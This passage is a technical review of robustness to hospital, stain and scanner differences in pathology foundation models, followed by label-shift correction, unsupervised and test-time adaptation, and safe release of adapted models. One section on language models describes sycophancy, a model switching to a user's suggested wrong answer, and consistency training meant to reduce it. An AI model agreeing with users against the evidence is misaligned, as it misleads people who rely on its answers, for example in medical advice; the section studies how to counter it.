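A value above 1 means that cancer type affects the features more than the center does. Only Virchow2 exceeded 1, scoring 1.2, while Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. A simple classifier could identify the center from any of the ten models' features with at least 93 percent accuracy. The center also affected the errors. When a nearest-neighbor classifier using Phikon-v2 chose the wrong cancer type for a patch, the closest patches of that wrong type came from the same center as the misclassified patch more than 95 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance.

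A larger study by Kömen, de Jong and others introduced PathoROB, a public benchmark with about 100,000 patches from 34 centers. It uses a different robustness index, which runs from 0 to 1:

index = SO / (SO + OS).

SO counts neighbors of the same biological class from another center, and OS counts neighbors of another class from the same center. Suppose a tumor patch has 11 neighbors: seven tumor patches from its own hospital, three tumor patches from other hospitals, and one normal patch from its own. The seven don't count, because their similarity could come from the tumor or the hospital. The other four give an index of 3/4, or 0.75. PathoROB adds up the counts over all patches before dividing.

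The 20 models in that study scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and robustness correlated at 0.692 with the amount of training data, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025). BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where part of the team works, reports that larger models trained on more diverse data and models that combined images with text reports did best. This fits the earlier evidence for broad pretraining, although comparing finished models cannot separate the effect of data from that of size or training method. A classifier could still identify the hospital from the models' features with 88 to 98 percent accuracy.

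### Encoding the hospital and relying on it

A model can encode which hospital a patch came from without making worse predictions. Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) showed this in an earlier study of nine models, *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* They trained tumor classifiers on 30,000 patches from two Dutch hospitals and varied how strongly the hospital correlated with the label. In the test data, all the normal patches came from the first hospital and all the tumor patches from the second.

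When each hospital supplied equal numbers of tumor and normal patches for training, accuracy was above 90 percent, even though the features identified the hospital almost perfectly. When all the tumor patches in training came from the first hospital and all the normal patches from the second, accuracy fell below the 50 percent expected from guessing, because the classifier had learned to recognize the hospital instead of the tumor.

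Balancing the training data is therefore the first remedy to try. However, it requires examples of both classes from every hospital, and this experiment tested it only on hospitals in the training data. A new hospital's stain could still resemble the stain of tumors from other hospitals.

Kömen and colleagues also tried stain normalization, which adjusts each patch's colors to match a reference. It improved tumor classification on the unbalanced data, but accuracy in the most extreme case stayed below chance. For most models, a linear classifier could still identify the hospital with over 97 percent accuracy. The PathoROB study added batch correction, which adjusts the features to remove differences between centers. BIFOLD says such corrections substantially reduce the risk, but Ebbert and Della Corte note that even using both methods did not eliminate the loss of accuracy across centers.

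A weaker signature does not guarantee better predictions either. Ebbert and Della Corte graded prostate cancer on slides left out of training. Of the seven models they tested, HistoEncoder, which was pretrained on prostate tissue, had the most recognizable slide signatures but also the highest accuracy, at 59.7 percent. Virchow2 had much weaker signatures and reached only 47.2 percent. The test used nine slides from one institution, so the ranking is uncertain, but the result is a good reason to measure task accuracy as well as robustness.

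### Fine-tuning the foundation model

In July 2026, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues at the company Waiv reported in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* that fine-tuning could improve both. They applied one procedure to ten models and tested each model before and after. The table gives averages over the ten.

| Measure | Before | After | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
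| PathoROB robustness index | 0.72 | 0.87 | 10 |
| Predicting gene activity (HEST), correlation | 0.398 | 0.411 | 9 |
| Tasks on whole slides (Patho-Bench), average score | 54.9 | 56.6 | 10 |
| Tasks on patches (THUNDER), sum of ranks, lower is better | 62 | 49 | 8 |

The gains on the tasks are real but modest. The paper also reports an average performance improvement of 43 percent, which corresponds to the change in the models' summed leaderboard ranks. Many models have similar scores, so a small gain in accuracy can move a model up several places.

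Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned Phikon-v2 without data from the five Dutch hospitals that supplied the CAMELYON slides. A clustering algorithm grouped the model's features for these slides before and after fine-tuning, and the clusters were scored on how well they matched hospital and tumor status, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. After fine-tuning, the hospital score fell from 0.46 to 0.01 and the tumor score rose from 0.00 to 0.67. The procedure therefore carried over to unfamiliar hospitals, at least in how it organized the features.

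Waiv released two of the fine-tuned models. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) notes that, as of September, Waiv had not disclosed the training objective, the data or how it constructed any training pairs. Other teams can test the released models on their own slides, but they cannot apply the method to a different model or check what data Waiv used.

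### An open recipe

The same paper presents SPECTRA, a method with public code. Its training data come from PLISM, a collection of 46 human tissue types stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven machines. Software has aligned the resulting 91 slides, so each of 16,278 locations appears in all of them. A training step works as follows:

1. Choose two combinations of stain and scanner, A and B, and 900 locations.
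2. Compute features for all 1,800 patches.
3. For each patch under A, have the model pick out the same location among the 900 patches under B. Do the same from B to A.
4. Update the model to make the correct choices more probable.

Apart from some extra weighting, the loss for location i is

−log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ],

where sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between location i under A and location j under B, and τ = 0.07. Suppose the correct pair has a similarity of 0.9 and each of the 899 wrong pairs has 0.5. The correct patch then gets a probability of 25 percent. If training lowers the wrong similarities to 0.3, the probability rises to 85 percent.

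The wrong pairs prevent the network from mapping every patch to the same point, because it could not then tell locations apart. All the candidates share one stain and scanner, so the model has to choose using the tissue.

SPECTRA trains small sets of added weights that make up less than 5 percent of each model, and the versions selected for testing came from the first 200 training steps. It raised the robustness index of all seven models tested, from a range of 0.47–0.86 to a range of 0.84–0.91. These gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers also used the index to decide when to stop training, which they did not do with the other benchmarks. AUC averaged over 38 slide classification tasks rose for every model, by 0.009 to 0.038.

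Calibration error increased for four of the seven models, so a hospital that uses the predicted probabilities would need to recalibrate them. On one set of patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large US collection, scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points in those 20. Each TCGA site code belongs to one institution and one cancer type, so a model that recognizes the site can guess the cancer type. The scores may have fallen because the models stopped using this shortcut or because they lost useful biological information, and the experiments do not show which.

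The second possibility is plausible because not all of SPECTRA's pairs are exact. A laboratory can scan one slice of tissue on several machines, but to compare stains it normally uses neighboring slices, which contain slightly different cells. Training the model to ignore every difference between neighboring slices may teach it to ignore some real biological differences.

### Whether adjusting the features is enough

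Adjusting the foundation model's features without changing the model would take less compute. Filiot and colleagues found some support for this approach. When they plotted one model's features for the same tissue on different scanners, the points formed similar shapes in different positions, as if each scanner had added a different constant to the features.

Subtracting a constant works only if a scanner affects all tissue equally. Suppose a feature is 10 for dense tissue and 4 for sparse tissue on one scanner, but 11 and 7 on another. With equal amounts of each tissue, the average difference is 2, and subtracting it from the second scanner's values gives 9 and 5, each still off by 1. CORAL would also correct the spread in this example, but it would miss distortions that don't change means or covariances.

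Filiot and colleagues tested where in the network the scanner's influence disappears by using features from each layer to match patches of the same tissue across five scanners. In the original model, matching was reliable only in the last few layers. After fine-tuning, it was equally reliable about eight layers earlier, and the final score rose from 0.91 to 0.99. They conclude that aligning feature statistics, as CORAL does, can reduce the shift but is too shallow to remove it.

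The layer results show that fine-tuning changed much more than the output, but they do not show that a good correction of the output would have failed. Other researchers report success with such corrections. Nguyen and Ho (*fmMAP*) transformed the features of eight foundation models, which made all eight robust according to the index and improved tissue classification. *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models* (Zhang, 2026) reports that removing hospital information with an adversarial method maintained or improved disease classification. Such corrections are therefore worth testing when a team cannot fine-tune its foundation model.

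### Checking the index

The Waiv paper acknowledges that the robustness index does not directly measure accuracy under shift on specific tasks, such as predicting survival. In a second paper from July 2026, *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens point out that the index counts a patch only if its nearest neighbors include at least one neighbor of either informative kind. On the CAMELYON data, only 10 to 46 percent of patches met this condition, depending on the model, so the index compares models on different patches.

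About 70 percent of Waiv's average gain in the index came from CAMELYON. The index rose by only 0.06 to 0.07 on the other two datasets.

Grisi and colleagues propose a margin, called CRoMa, that covers every patch:

margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO).

Here d_SO is the average distance to the five nearest patches of the same class from other centers, and d_OS is the average distance to the five nearest patches of another class from the same center. If d_SO is 0.2 and d_OS is 0.3, the margin is 0.2. A negative margin means the center matters more than the biology for that patch.

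The margin and the index ranked 20 models in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.95 on CAMELYON, so the index seems adequate for comparing models. But a model with a good average can still have many vulnerable patches. The share of patches with a margin of zero or less ranged from 9 percent for GenBio-PathFM to 99 percent for Hibou-L. The worst tenth of patches had a negative average margin for every model on all three datasets.

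Both measures also predicted how much accuracy a classifier would lose when its training data linked the hospital to the label. The correlation between CRoMa and resistance to this loss was 0.88 to 0.93 at hospitals in the training data. It was 0.64 to 0.85 at unseen hospitals, where other differences also affect accuracy. Grisi and colleagues' main comparison supports the use of the index, but it does not independently confirm Waiv's gains because it did not include Waiv's fine-tuned models.

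### Training the final classifier on pairs

Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from patients in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology*. They left eight foundation models unchanged and trained the smaller network that turns patch features into a prediction for the patient. Most of their training slides had been scanned on two scanners. To the usual label loss they added a loss like SPECTRA's, which brings the representations of matching patches closer together, and a penalty on the squared difference between the two predictions for the same slide.

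The penalty on predictions is useful because similar features can produce different outputs. For example, if the features from two scans differ by 0.01, a later layer that multiplies this difference by 50 can change the diagnosis.

One task was to predict survival after surgery for colorectal cancer. The test used slides from about 3,000 patients in a separate clinical trial. Most patients had one slide scanned on five machines, and some had a second slice of the tumor that another laboratory had stained and scanned. Henriksen and colleagues measured inconsistency as the spread of a patient's scores across these images, relative to the overall scale of the scores. Accuracy stayed similar or improved, and inconsistency fell from about 0.25 to below 0.1 for six of the eight foundation models.

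The second task was to predict whether an early cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, and accuracy improved with all eight foundation models. With Virchow2, AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.73, and agreement between classifications of the same patient's images rose from 83 to 97 percent. The 294 test patients came from 21 Dutch hospitals that were not in the training data, but their slides were scanned with the same two types of scanner as the training slides.

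Too strong a penalty reduced accuracy. A large enough penalty pushes the model toward giving every patient the same score, such as 0.5, which is perfectly consistent but useless. The best penalty weight ranged from 7.5 to 150, depending on the task and the foundation model, so a team has to tune it on labeled cases, using both accuracy and consistency to choose.

Rescanning slides costs money, but only the training slides need a second scan. For the lymph node task, Henriksen and colleagues also used slides with a single scan, pairing each patch with an artificially distorted copy. They expect such copies to help less than real scans. A simpler alternative is to add variety to the training data without an invariance penalty. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft tissue tumors, found that foundation models were more robust to new stains and scanners when training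 included a small number of slides with varied staining. A team needs to compare its matched-pair method with ordinary training on the same extra scans to tell whether the penalty or the additional data helped.

### Removing demographic information

Treating a patient's age, sex or race as another nuisance factor to remove is riskier, because no one can X-ray the same chest at 40 and at 70 with everything else unchanged. A team has to compare different patients, whose health may also differ.

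The counting argument about tumor frequencies at two hospitals also applies to groups of patients. If 30 percent of older patients and 5 percent of younger ones have a disease, and a model's features have the same distribution in both groups, then the model's error rates on the two groups must sum to at least 25 percent.

Whether the model needs information about the patient's age depends on why disease rates differ by age. If the disease becomes more common with age everywhere, age is useful evidence. If younger patients at the source hospital came from routine screening and older ones came because they had symptoms, the difference may disappear at a hospital that recruits patients differently. The images and labels from the source hospital can be the same in both cases.

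Tests at other hospitals are therefore essential. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied whether models that use demographic shortcuts make unfair predictions, both on data like their training data and on external data. It covers radiology, dermatology and ophthalmology, and includes six chest X-ray datasets. A team that removes demographic information should likewise compare error rates and calibration for each group at several hospitals, with and without the removal, because equal error rates at the source hospital are weak evidence of equal error rates elsewhere.

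If age carries real risk information, the team can give it to the model as a separate input. Doctors can then see that the model uses age, and the team can adjust age's influence at a new hospital without retraining the image features.

### Consistency training for language models

Matched pairs are much easier to make for language models, because software can add irrelevant text to a prompt. For example, a user might ask a factual question and then add, "I think the answer is B." A model that tends to agree with users may switch to B even if it would otherwise have answered correctly. Consistency training aims to prevent this:

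1. Record the model's answer to the original question.
2. Add the irrelevant text to the question.
3. Train the model to give the recorded answer to the altered question.

A variant trains the model to produce matching internal features, as well as matching answers, for the original and altered questions. Neither version needs human labels, but both carry the model's existing mistakes over to the altered questions. If the model answers 80 percent of the original questions correctly, a perfectly consistent model will also answer 80 percent of the altered ones correctly.

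The user's guess may also be useful. Suppose a model is right 95 percent of the time when the user suggests the correct answer, 60 percent when the user suggests a wrong one, and 80 percent after being trained to ignore suggestions. If users are right 70 percent of the time, the model's accuracy with their guesses is 84.5 percent, so the training would reduce it. The training raises accuracy only if users are right less than about 57 percent of the time. A team might still prefer the more consistent model if agreeing with a mistaken user is especially harmful, as it could be in medical advice.

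Some additions to a prompt should change the answer. A model that has learned to ignore incidental remarks could also ignore "I am allergic to penicillin" and recommend a dangerous drug. Tests should therefore include relevant additions as well as irrelevant ones, and check that the model still responds to the relevant ones.

### Which factors to remove

A factor is safe to remove if changing it alone would never change the correct answer. The scanner meets this condition if both images are clear enough to show the relevant cells. Staining mostly meets it, although color can carry diagnostic information, and paired images from neighboring slices match only approximately. A patient's age often does not meet the condition.

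Images from different hospitals differ partly because of the scanner and stain, which the model should ignore, and partly because the hospitals treat different patients. De Jong and colleagues argue that the features representing the hospital probably overlap with those representing biology, so it may be impossible to remove the hospital's influence afterward without losing medical information. Matched pairs reduce this problem because both images come from the same patient and differ only in the scanner or the stain.

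A team can still use the hospital's disease rate by training the image features to ignore the scanner and then correcting the predicted probabilities for that rate, as it would for any label shift. The model then does not have to infer the rate from the color of the slides.

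## Deciding whether to adapt to unlabeled deployment data

To correct a model for a hospital's disease rate, a team needs the rate, which a new hospital may never have measured. The team can estimate it from the hospital's unlabeled slides. It can also use those slides to retrain the model before deployment or to keep updating it during use. It makes sense to try the smallest change first, because a larger one alters more of a system the team has already tested.

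### Correcting for changed class frequencies

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity (the share of normal cases it leaves unflagged) of 0.9. At a new hospital, it flags 18 percent of cases. If π is the share of cases with the disease, then

0.90π + 0.10(1 − π) = 0.18,

which gives π = (0.18 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 10 percent. Half of the flagged cases are therefore false alarms. The team can then correct each predicted probability with Bayes' rule, as it would with a known rate. This correction leaves the network's weights alone, and the team can undo it at any time.

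Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extended this calculation to any number of classes. Their method solves one equation per class, using the confusion matrix, which records how often the model predicts each class for cases of each true class. The method works even if the model is biased or badly calibrated, but the matrix must be invertible. For example, if two diseases produce the same mix of predictions, counting predictions cannot show how common each disease is.

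A weak classifier also magnifies sampling error. With 1,000 unlabeled cases, the 18 percent figure has a margin of error of about ±2.4 points, which becomes ±3 points in the estimate of π. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the same ±2.4 points would become ±12 points.

Another method uses the predicted probabilities instead of counting flagged cases:

1. Start with the class frequencies in the source data.
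2. Adjust every target prediction to the current frequencies with Bayes' rule.
3. Average the adjusted predictions to get new frequencies.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the frequencies stop changing.

Maximum likelihood adaptation to label shift finds the class frequencies that make the target data most likely, provided that the model's probabilities are calibrated. Modern neural networks' probabilities usually are not. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, found that once the model was suitably calibrated on source data, this method was a strong competitor to newer ones that require retraining the model.

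*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) examined 30 medical classification tasks and found that an uncorrected change in disease rates can distort predicted probabilities, leave the decision threshold in the wrong place and make validation scores misleading. Adjusting the classifier to an estimate of the new rate improved its decisions without new annotations.

All of these methods assume pure label shift, so they can fail if the images change too. If a new scanner raised the false alarm rate from 10 to about 14 percent, the detector would flag 18 percent of cases when only 5 percent had the disease, and the formula would still estimate a disease rate of 10 percent. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) describes a check that estimates the new class frequencies, adjusts the comparison data to match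 them, and tests whether the two sets of images still differ. If they do, the image characteristics have changed as well, and correcting the frequencies is not enough. Labeling a small random sample of cases checks the estimate more directly.

### Continued pretraining on target images

A team can also continue a network's label-free pretraining on the target hospital's slides, then fine-tune the network on the labeled source slides. During pretraining, the network might learn to fill in hidden parts of an image, or to recognize that two altered images come from the same patch. SwAV, one such pretraining method, did best on Camelyon17 but did worse than ordinary training on some other tasks.

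Because this training never uses the model's guesses about which patches are tumor, it cannot reinforce wrong guesses. It also doesn't force the target features to match the source features, so a difference in tumor frequency does less harm than with DANN. But the source labels still determine how the final classifier uses the features, and too much training on one hospital's slides could erase knowledge from the original pretraining. The method is most promising for specialized images that the original pretraining covered poorly, and a team should compare the result with the same model fine-tuned without this extra training.

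### Self-training

In the simplest form of self-training, a team trains a model on the source labels, uses it to label the target images, and trains a new model on both sets. The new model then learns the old one's mistakes as if they were correct. Most current methods instead update the labels throughout training, using two copies of the network called the teacher and the student. A typical training step works as follows:

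1. The teacher predicts labels for a target image.
2. The student predicts labels for a harder version of the image, for example with 70 percent of it hidden.
3. An update moves the student's predictions closer to the source labels and to the teacher's labels. The teacher's labels count for less when it is unsure of many of them.
4. The teacher's weights move slightly toward the student's: θ_teacher ← 0.999 θ_teacher + 0.001 θ_student.

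The slow update averages out errors that come and go during training, but not errors the student makes consistently, such as always labeling a tram as a bus.

Much of the evidence on self-training comes from driving scenes, where a model must label every pixel as road, car, person and so on. The usual score is mIoU, or mean intersection over union. For each class, researchers count the pixels that have that class in both the model's output and the true labels, divide by the number that have it in either, then average over the classes. If a model labels 100 pixels as "person", 120 pixels are truly "person", and 80 are in both groups, the score for that class is 80/140, or 57 percent.

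In *Exploring the Benefits of Vision Foundation Models for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Englert, Piva and colleagues (2024) measured how much each part of such a method contributes. They trained a model on labeled scenes from the video game GTA5 and adapted it to Cityscapes, a set of real street scenes. The score was 62.9 without adaptation, 72.8 with pseudo-labels, and 77.1 when they also hid parts of the student's images.

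In *VFM-UDA++*, a later version of the method, Englert and Dubbelman (2025) found that preserving the pretrained features mattered more than the slow teacher. Removing the teacher lowered performance by 1 point, while training the pretrained layers as fast as the new ones lowered it by 10. Researchers who compare methods carelessly could therefore attribute a gain from careful fine-tuning to adaptation.

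### What adaptation adds on driving scenes

Englert, Kerssies and Dubbelman (2025), in *What is the Added Value of UDA in the VFM Era?* (VFM means vision foundation model), tested whether adaptation still helps when a team has a strong pretrained model and broad source data. They started every model from the large version of DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, and used the same architecture with and without adaptation. Their adaptation method, VFM-UDA++, uses self-training with a slowly updated teacher model. The target dataset was Cityscapes, and they used its training images without labels except where noted.

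The synthetic sources were GTA5, SYNTHIA, UrbanSyn and Synscapes. The real ones were BDD, Mapillary Vistas and ACDC, which focuses on fog, night, rain and snow. The table gives mIoU on Cityscapes.

| Labeled source data | Source-only fine-tuning | UDA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA5 | 71.8 | 79.8 | +8.0 |
| GTA5, SYNTHIA, UrbanSyn | 79.7 | 81.5 | +1.8 |
| GTA5, SYNTHIA, Synscapes | 75.9 | 80.8 | +4.9 |
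| BDD | 77.7 | 80.3 | +2.6 |
| BDD, Vistas, ACDC | 83.0 | 82.7 | −0.3 |

Adding two synthetic datasets to GTA5 raised the source-only score by 7.9 points, almost the same gain as unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA) gave with GTA5 alone. With real data, adding labeled data from Vistas and ACDC to BDD raised the source-only score from 77.7 to 83.0, twice the gain from UDA with BDD alone. UDA then gave no further improvement. A model trained on all the Cityscapes labels scored about 85.

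The 0.3-point loss is probably noise. Englert and Dubbelman ran a smaller model with the same method six times, and the scores ranged from 78.8 to 79.5.

Unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA) helped more when the synthetic mix was worse. Replacing UrbanSyn with Synscapes lowered the source-only score by 3.8 points but the UDA score by only 0.7. When Englert and colleagues also added unlabeled images from four other real datasets, UDA reached 82.2, 6.3 points above source-only fine-tuning. They suggest that the target images constrain the model, making it less sensitive to the source data. This is an advantage for a team without target labels, which might not discover that it had chosen the worse mix.

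In the other runs, extra unlabeled images made almost no difference. With GTA5 as the source, adding more Cityscapes images changed the score from 79.8 to 79.5, and adding the four other datasets changed it to 80.3. With GTA5, SYNTHIA and UrbanSyn together as the source, the corresponding scores were 81.5, 81.5 and 81.3. Kalluri and colleagues similarly found that a quarter of the unlabeled images was usually enough.

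More varied unlabeled data can hurt when the target is narrow. In an earlier experiment by Englert and Dubbelman with GTA5 as the labeled source, replacing the unlabeled Cityscapes images with a mix of five datasets lowered the Cityscapes score from 77.1 to 73.4. It raised the score on WildDash2, a varied set of difficult scenes that the model had not trained on, from 61.3 to 63.0. Using broader labeled source data removed most of the loss on Cityscapes.

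Englert and colleagues also used labels for 186 images from the target dataset, Cityscapes, a sixteenth of its training set. They first trained each model as before, with or without UDA. They then trained the source-only model on the 186 labeled images, and the UDA model on those and the unlabeled images together.

| First-stage source data | Source-only, then 186 labels | UDA, then 186 labels | All Cityscapes labels |
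|---|---|---|---|
| GTA5, SYNTHIA, UrbanSyn | 83.0 | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| BDD, Vistas, ACDC | 83.5 | 84.7 | 84.7 |

Unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA) with 186 labeled examples matched training on all 2,975. But with the synthetic sources, the 186 labels alone raised the source-only score by 3.3 points, while UDA alone raised it by 1.8. A team that can label a few hundred examples should do that first, then test whether adaptation improves the model enough to justify the extra work.

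Adapting the models to Cityscapes with UDA improved their WildDash2 scores in every comparison, including the one in which it did not help on Cityscapes.

Englert and colleagues doubt that gains of a few points justify the added complexity of unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA) for most self-driving systems. They see it as a fallback for when the gap between source and target is large and no target labels are available. Their results support this view for large models and well-covered street scenes. But they used one adaptation method and one fairly narrow target, so their results are weak evidence about unusual sensors or medical images, where broad labeled data may not exist.

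### Small models gain more

Many cars, robots and medical devices cannot run a large model fast enough. Pretraining and source labels leave small models further from the accuracy they could reach, so unlabeled target images have more to add. Englert and Dubbelman compared three sizes of DINOv2 on Cityscapes:

| Model | GTA5 only: source-only → UDA | Three synthetic sources: source-only → UDA |
|---|---|---|
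| Small | 62.2 → 76.6 (+14.4) | 69.4 → 77.9 (+8.5) |
| Base | 68.5 → 79.1 (+10.6) | 73.8 → 80.6 (+6.8) |
| Large | 71.8 → 79.8 (+8.0) | 75.9 → 82.2 (+6.3) |

Englert, Piva and colleagues (2024) found a gain of 3.4 points for the base model but only 0.4 for the large one when both the source and target images were real.

Small models, though, tend to produce poor pseudo-labels for their own training. *DUDA* (Kang, Mithun and colleagues, 2025) reports that the smallest network in one family scores 76.2 on Cityscapes when trained on the true labels, compared with 82.4 for the largest. Since the small network can learn the task fairly well, its much lower scores after self-training are more likely due to bad pseudo-labels than to limited capacity. In DUDA, a large teacher and a large student adapt to the target together, and the large teacher also labels target images for the small model.

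DUDA raised the smallest network's score from 59.5 to 71.7, while a much larger network in the same family went from 74.3 to 76.7. The smallest network had almost completely failed to recognize trains, scoring 0.4 on that class, and DUDA raised that score to 71.2. Training took about 80 hours on a single graphics processor, according to Kang and colleagues, but the finished model needs no more computation to run.

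Lavoie, Mahmoud and Waslander (2025) used an even simpler teacher in *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection*. They froze the largest DINOv2 model, trained a detection layer on top using only Cityscapes labels, and used the resulting model to label daytime BDD images once. A small detector then trained on both sets of labels, with an added loss that pulled its features toward those of DINOv2. The table gives mean average precision (mAP), a score out of 100 that rewards finding objects without false detections.

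| Small detector | Source-only | Labels from its own slow teacher | Labels from the large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 29.1 | 30.1 | 47.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 37.9 | 42.7 | 52.5 |
| Small vision transformer | 43.9 | 47.1 | 53.9 |
| FCOS | 33.1 | collapsed | 51.8 |

When Lavoie and colleagues trained FCOS, a different type of detector, on its own labels, it collapsed at every confidence threshold they tried. Training it on the large model's labels worked well.

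The large model scored 51.1 on BDD without training on BDD images. Adaptation here mainly transfers the large model's knowledge to a smaller one, using images from the place where the smaller one will be deployed. A team that can deploy the large model may not need this step.

Training on target labels can still work better than adapting to unlabeled data if there are enough labels. On BDD, with almost 37,000 training images, a VGG16 detector trained on target labels scored 54.4, compared with 47.8 for the adapted detector. But on the fog, night, rain and snow images of ACDC, with only 400 training images per condition, the adapted detector beat one trained on target labels alone in all four conditions. At night it scored 36.4, which is far from reliable but much better than the 24.6 from target labels alone or the 19.7 from source-only training.

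### Updating the model during use

Test-time adaptation lets a model respond to fog or a faulty camera within minutes. But the model also learns from its own wrong predictions as if they were correct, and nobody checks the result.

The order in which cases arrive can also hurt methods such as Tent, which normalize features batch by batch. Suppose tumor patches average 8 on some feature and normal patches average 2. In an evenly mixed batch the mean is 5, so tumor patches stand out by 3 after the network subtracts the batch mean. In a batch of only tumor patches the mean is 8, so they no longer stand out. A hospital that scans one patient at a time, or a car in a long tunnel, will regularly produce similarly uniform batches.

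In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) studied model collapse, in which accumulated errors lead a model to predict only a few classes for all inputs. They used long streams of photographs with gradually changing distortions, such as blur and noise, at three levels of difficulty. The table gives accuracy for a vision transformer.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
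|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 54.9% | 41.7% | 14.8% |
| ETA | 45.1% | 33.7% | 1.2% |
| REM | 66.2% | 58.0% | 11.0% |
| ROID | 60.9% | 52.2% | 14.3% |
| ROID with resets at fixed intervals | 60.6% | 51.7% | 25.7% |
| ROID with adaptive resets | 61.5% | 53.6% | 28.1% |

REM, a method from 2025, gained 11 points on the easy streams but fell below the unadapted model on the hard ones. A team that tested it only on easy streams would not see the drop on hard ones.

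Resetting a model to its original weights removes accumulated errors along with anything useful it has learned since. Lim and colleagues' adaptive method resets when the current predictions are more concentrated on a few classes than their running average. It resets only the layers nearest the output unless the concentration is severe. Without labels, the method cannot distinguish a collapsing model from a batch that really is mostly one class. Lim and colleagues found that unnecessary resets did little harm and could even help, because such a batch is bad to learn from. Even so, the best result on the hard streams was 28 percent, which is too low for any use that depends on the answer.

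A slowly updated teacher model can delay collapse during test-time adaptation without preventing it. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, tested four methods that rely on such a teacher. They ran each method on five long tests, made up of standard test sequences repeated 20 times and one long benchmark, with two batch sizes per test. In 21 of the 40 runs, accuracy ended at least 1 percent below that of the unadapted model. Most of these methods had looked safe on sequences of the usual length.

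The delay follows from the formula for the teacher, in which the original weights have a share of 0.999ⁿ after n updates. That share is 37 percent after 1,000 updates and less than 1 percent after 5,000. By then the teacher is an average of recent students that all learned from earlier versions of the teacher, with no labeled source data to correct their errors.

Sójka and colleagues therefore froze the teacher at its original weights and updated only the student. Accuracy then fell below the unadapted model's in only three of the 40 runs, all with small batches. But freezing the teacher can also limit how much the student improves. On one long test of distorted photographs, the CoTTA method reached 52.8 percent accuracy with its usual teacher and 35.4 percent with a frozen one, compared with 18.0 percent for the unadapted model.

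Sójka and colleagues also counted negative flips, cases that the original model gets right and the adapted one gets wrong. In most experiments, their rate rose over time with slowly updated teachers but stayed level with frozen ones. It rose even in some runs where overall accuracy looked good, including CoTTA's. When they gave CoTTA a teacher that updated even more slowly, it beat the frozen teacher over 20 repetitions but fell far below it by 100.

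Settings that seem minor can also change accuracy greatly. On a set of images in several artistic styles, CoTTA scored 45.6 percent with batches of 64 images and 6.0 percent with batches of ten, compared with 54.7 percent for no adaptation. Multiplying its learning rate by ten on a simple ten-class task reduced accuracy from 56 percent to 10 percent, which is chance. A team would have to tune these settings without labels while the model is in use, which is harder than the similar tuning problem with UDA before deployment.

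Speed also matters, because a self-driving car cannot wait for its model to finish updating. *Tempora* (2026) ran more than 750 evaluations under time limits and found that a method's rank without a time limit did not predict its rank with one. Some methods' accuracy gains did not justify the extra time they took.

### Releasing an adapted model safely

Changing a model's weights makes it a new model, so the old model's test results no longer describe it, even if average accuracy has risen. A car is not safer if it recognizes more bicycles but recognizes the road less reliably. When Kang and colleagues adapted the smallest network from clear to bad weather, adding DUDA to one self-training method raised mIoU from 44.9 to 53.1 but lowered the score for road from 79.0 to 64.0.

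A team should run the adapted and original models on the same labeled target cases. Suppose that on 500 cases, the adapted model corrects 30 of the original's errors and makes 18 new ones. Accuracy rises by 2.4 points, but the 95 percent interval is about ±2.7 points, so the improvement may be due to chance. The team should also examine each of the 18 new errors, because they could all be missed tumors.

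For a yes-or-no task, the team can compare the two models more efficiently by running both on 5,000 unlabeled cases and having an expert label only the cases on which they disagree. Exactly one model is right in each of those cases, and the cases on which they agree don't affect the difference in accuracy. If the models disagree as often as before, this takes about 480 labels and narrows the interval to about ±0.9 points. The team still needs to label a random sample to measure overall accuracy, because this comparison misses errors that both models make.

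Each release should include a frozen fallback, the last validated version with its preprocessing, thresholds and class-frequency correction. Running the new model silently beside it for a period shows how often their decisions would differ, before the new model affects any patient or passenger. Every logged prediction should record which version produced it, so that after a rollback the team can find and review the cases the faulty version handled. A fallback is safe only in conditions where the original model was good enough. If fog has made both versions unreliable, the system has to hand over to a person or stop.

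A model that updates itself after every batch never stays the same long enough for the team to validate it in this way. The team can validate only the updating procedure, on streams at least as long as the time between resets, with small batches, long runs of a single class and the worst conditions it expects. That is weaker evidence than a test of fixed weights. Where errors can hurt people, the better default is to collect the unlabeled cases, adapt the model offline, validate it and release it with frozen weights. (Medical devices and vehicles are also subject to rules on model updates.)

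Adapting to unlabeled deployment data is therefore worthwhile only under fairly narrow conditions. A model trained on the source data must perform substantially worse on the deployment data, and there must be no way to close that gap with less effort by using a better pretrained model, broader labeled data or a few hundred deployment labels. The labeling rule must be the same in the source and deployment data, and the team must have enough deployment labels to confirm that the adapted model is better.

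| Situation | What to do | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Only the class frequencies have changed | Correct the probabilities and thresholds; keep the weights | The estimated frequency, on a random labeled sample |
| The target uses a different labeling rule | Collect target labels; don't adapt without them | Which cases the two rules treat differently |
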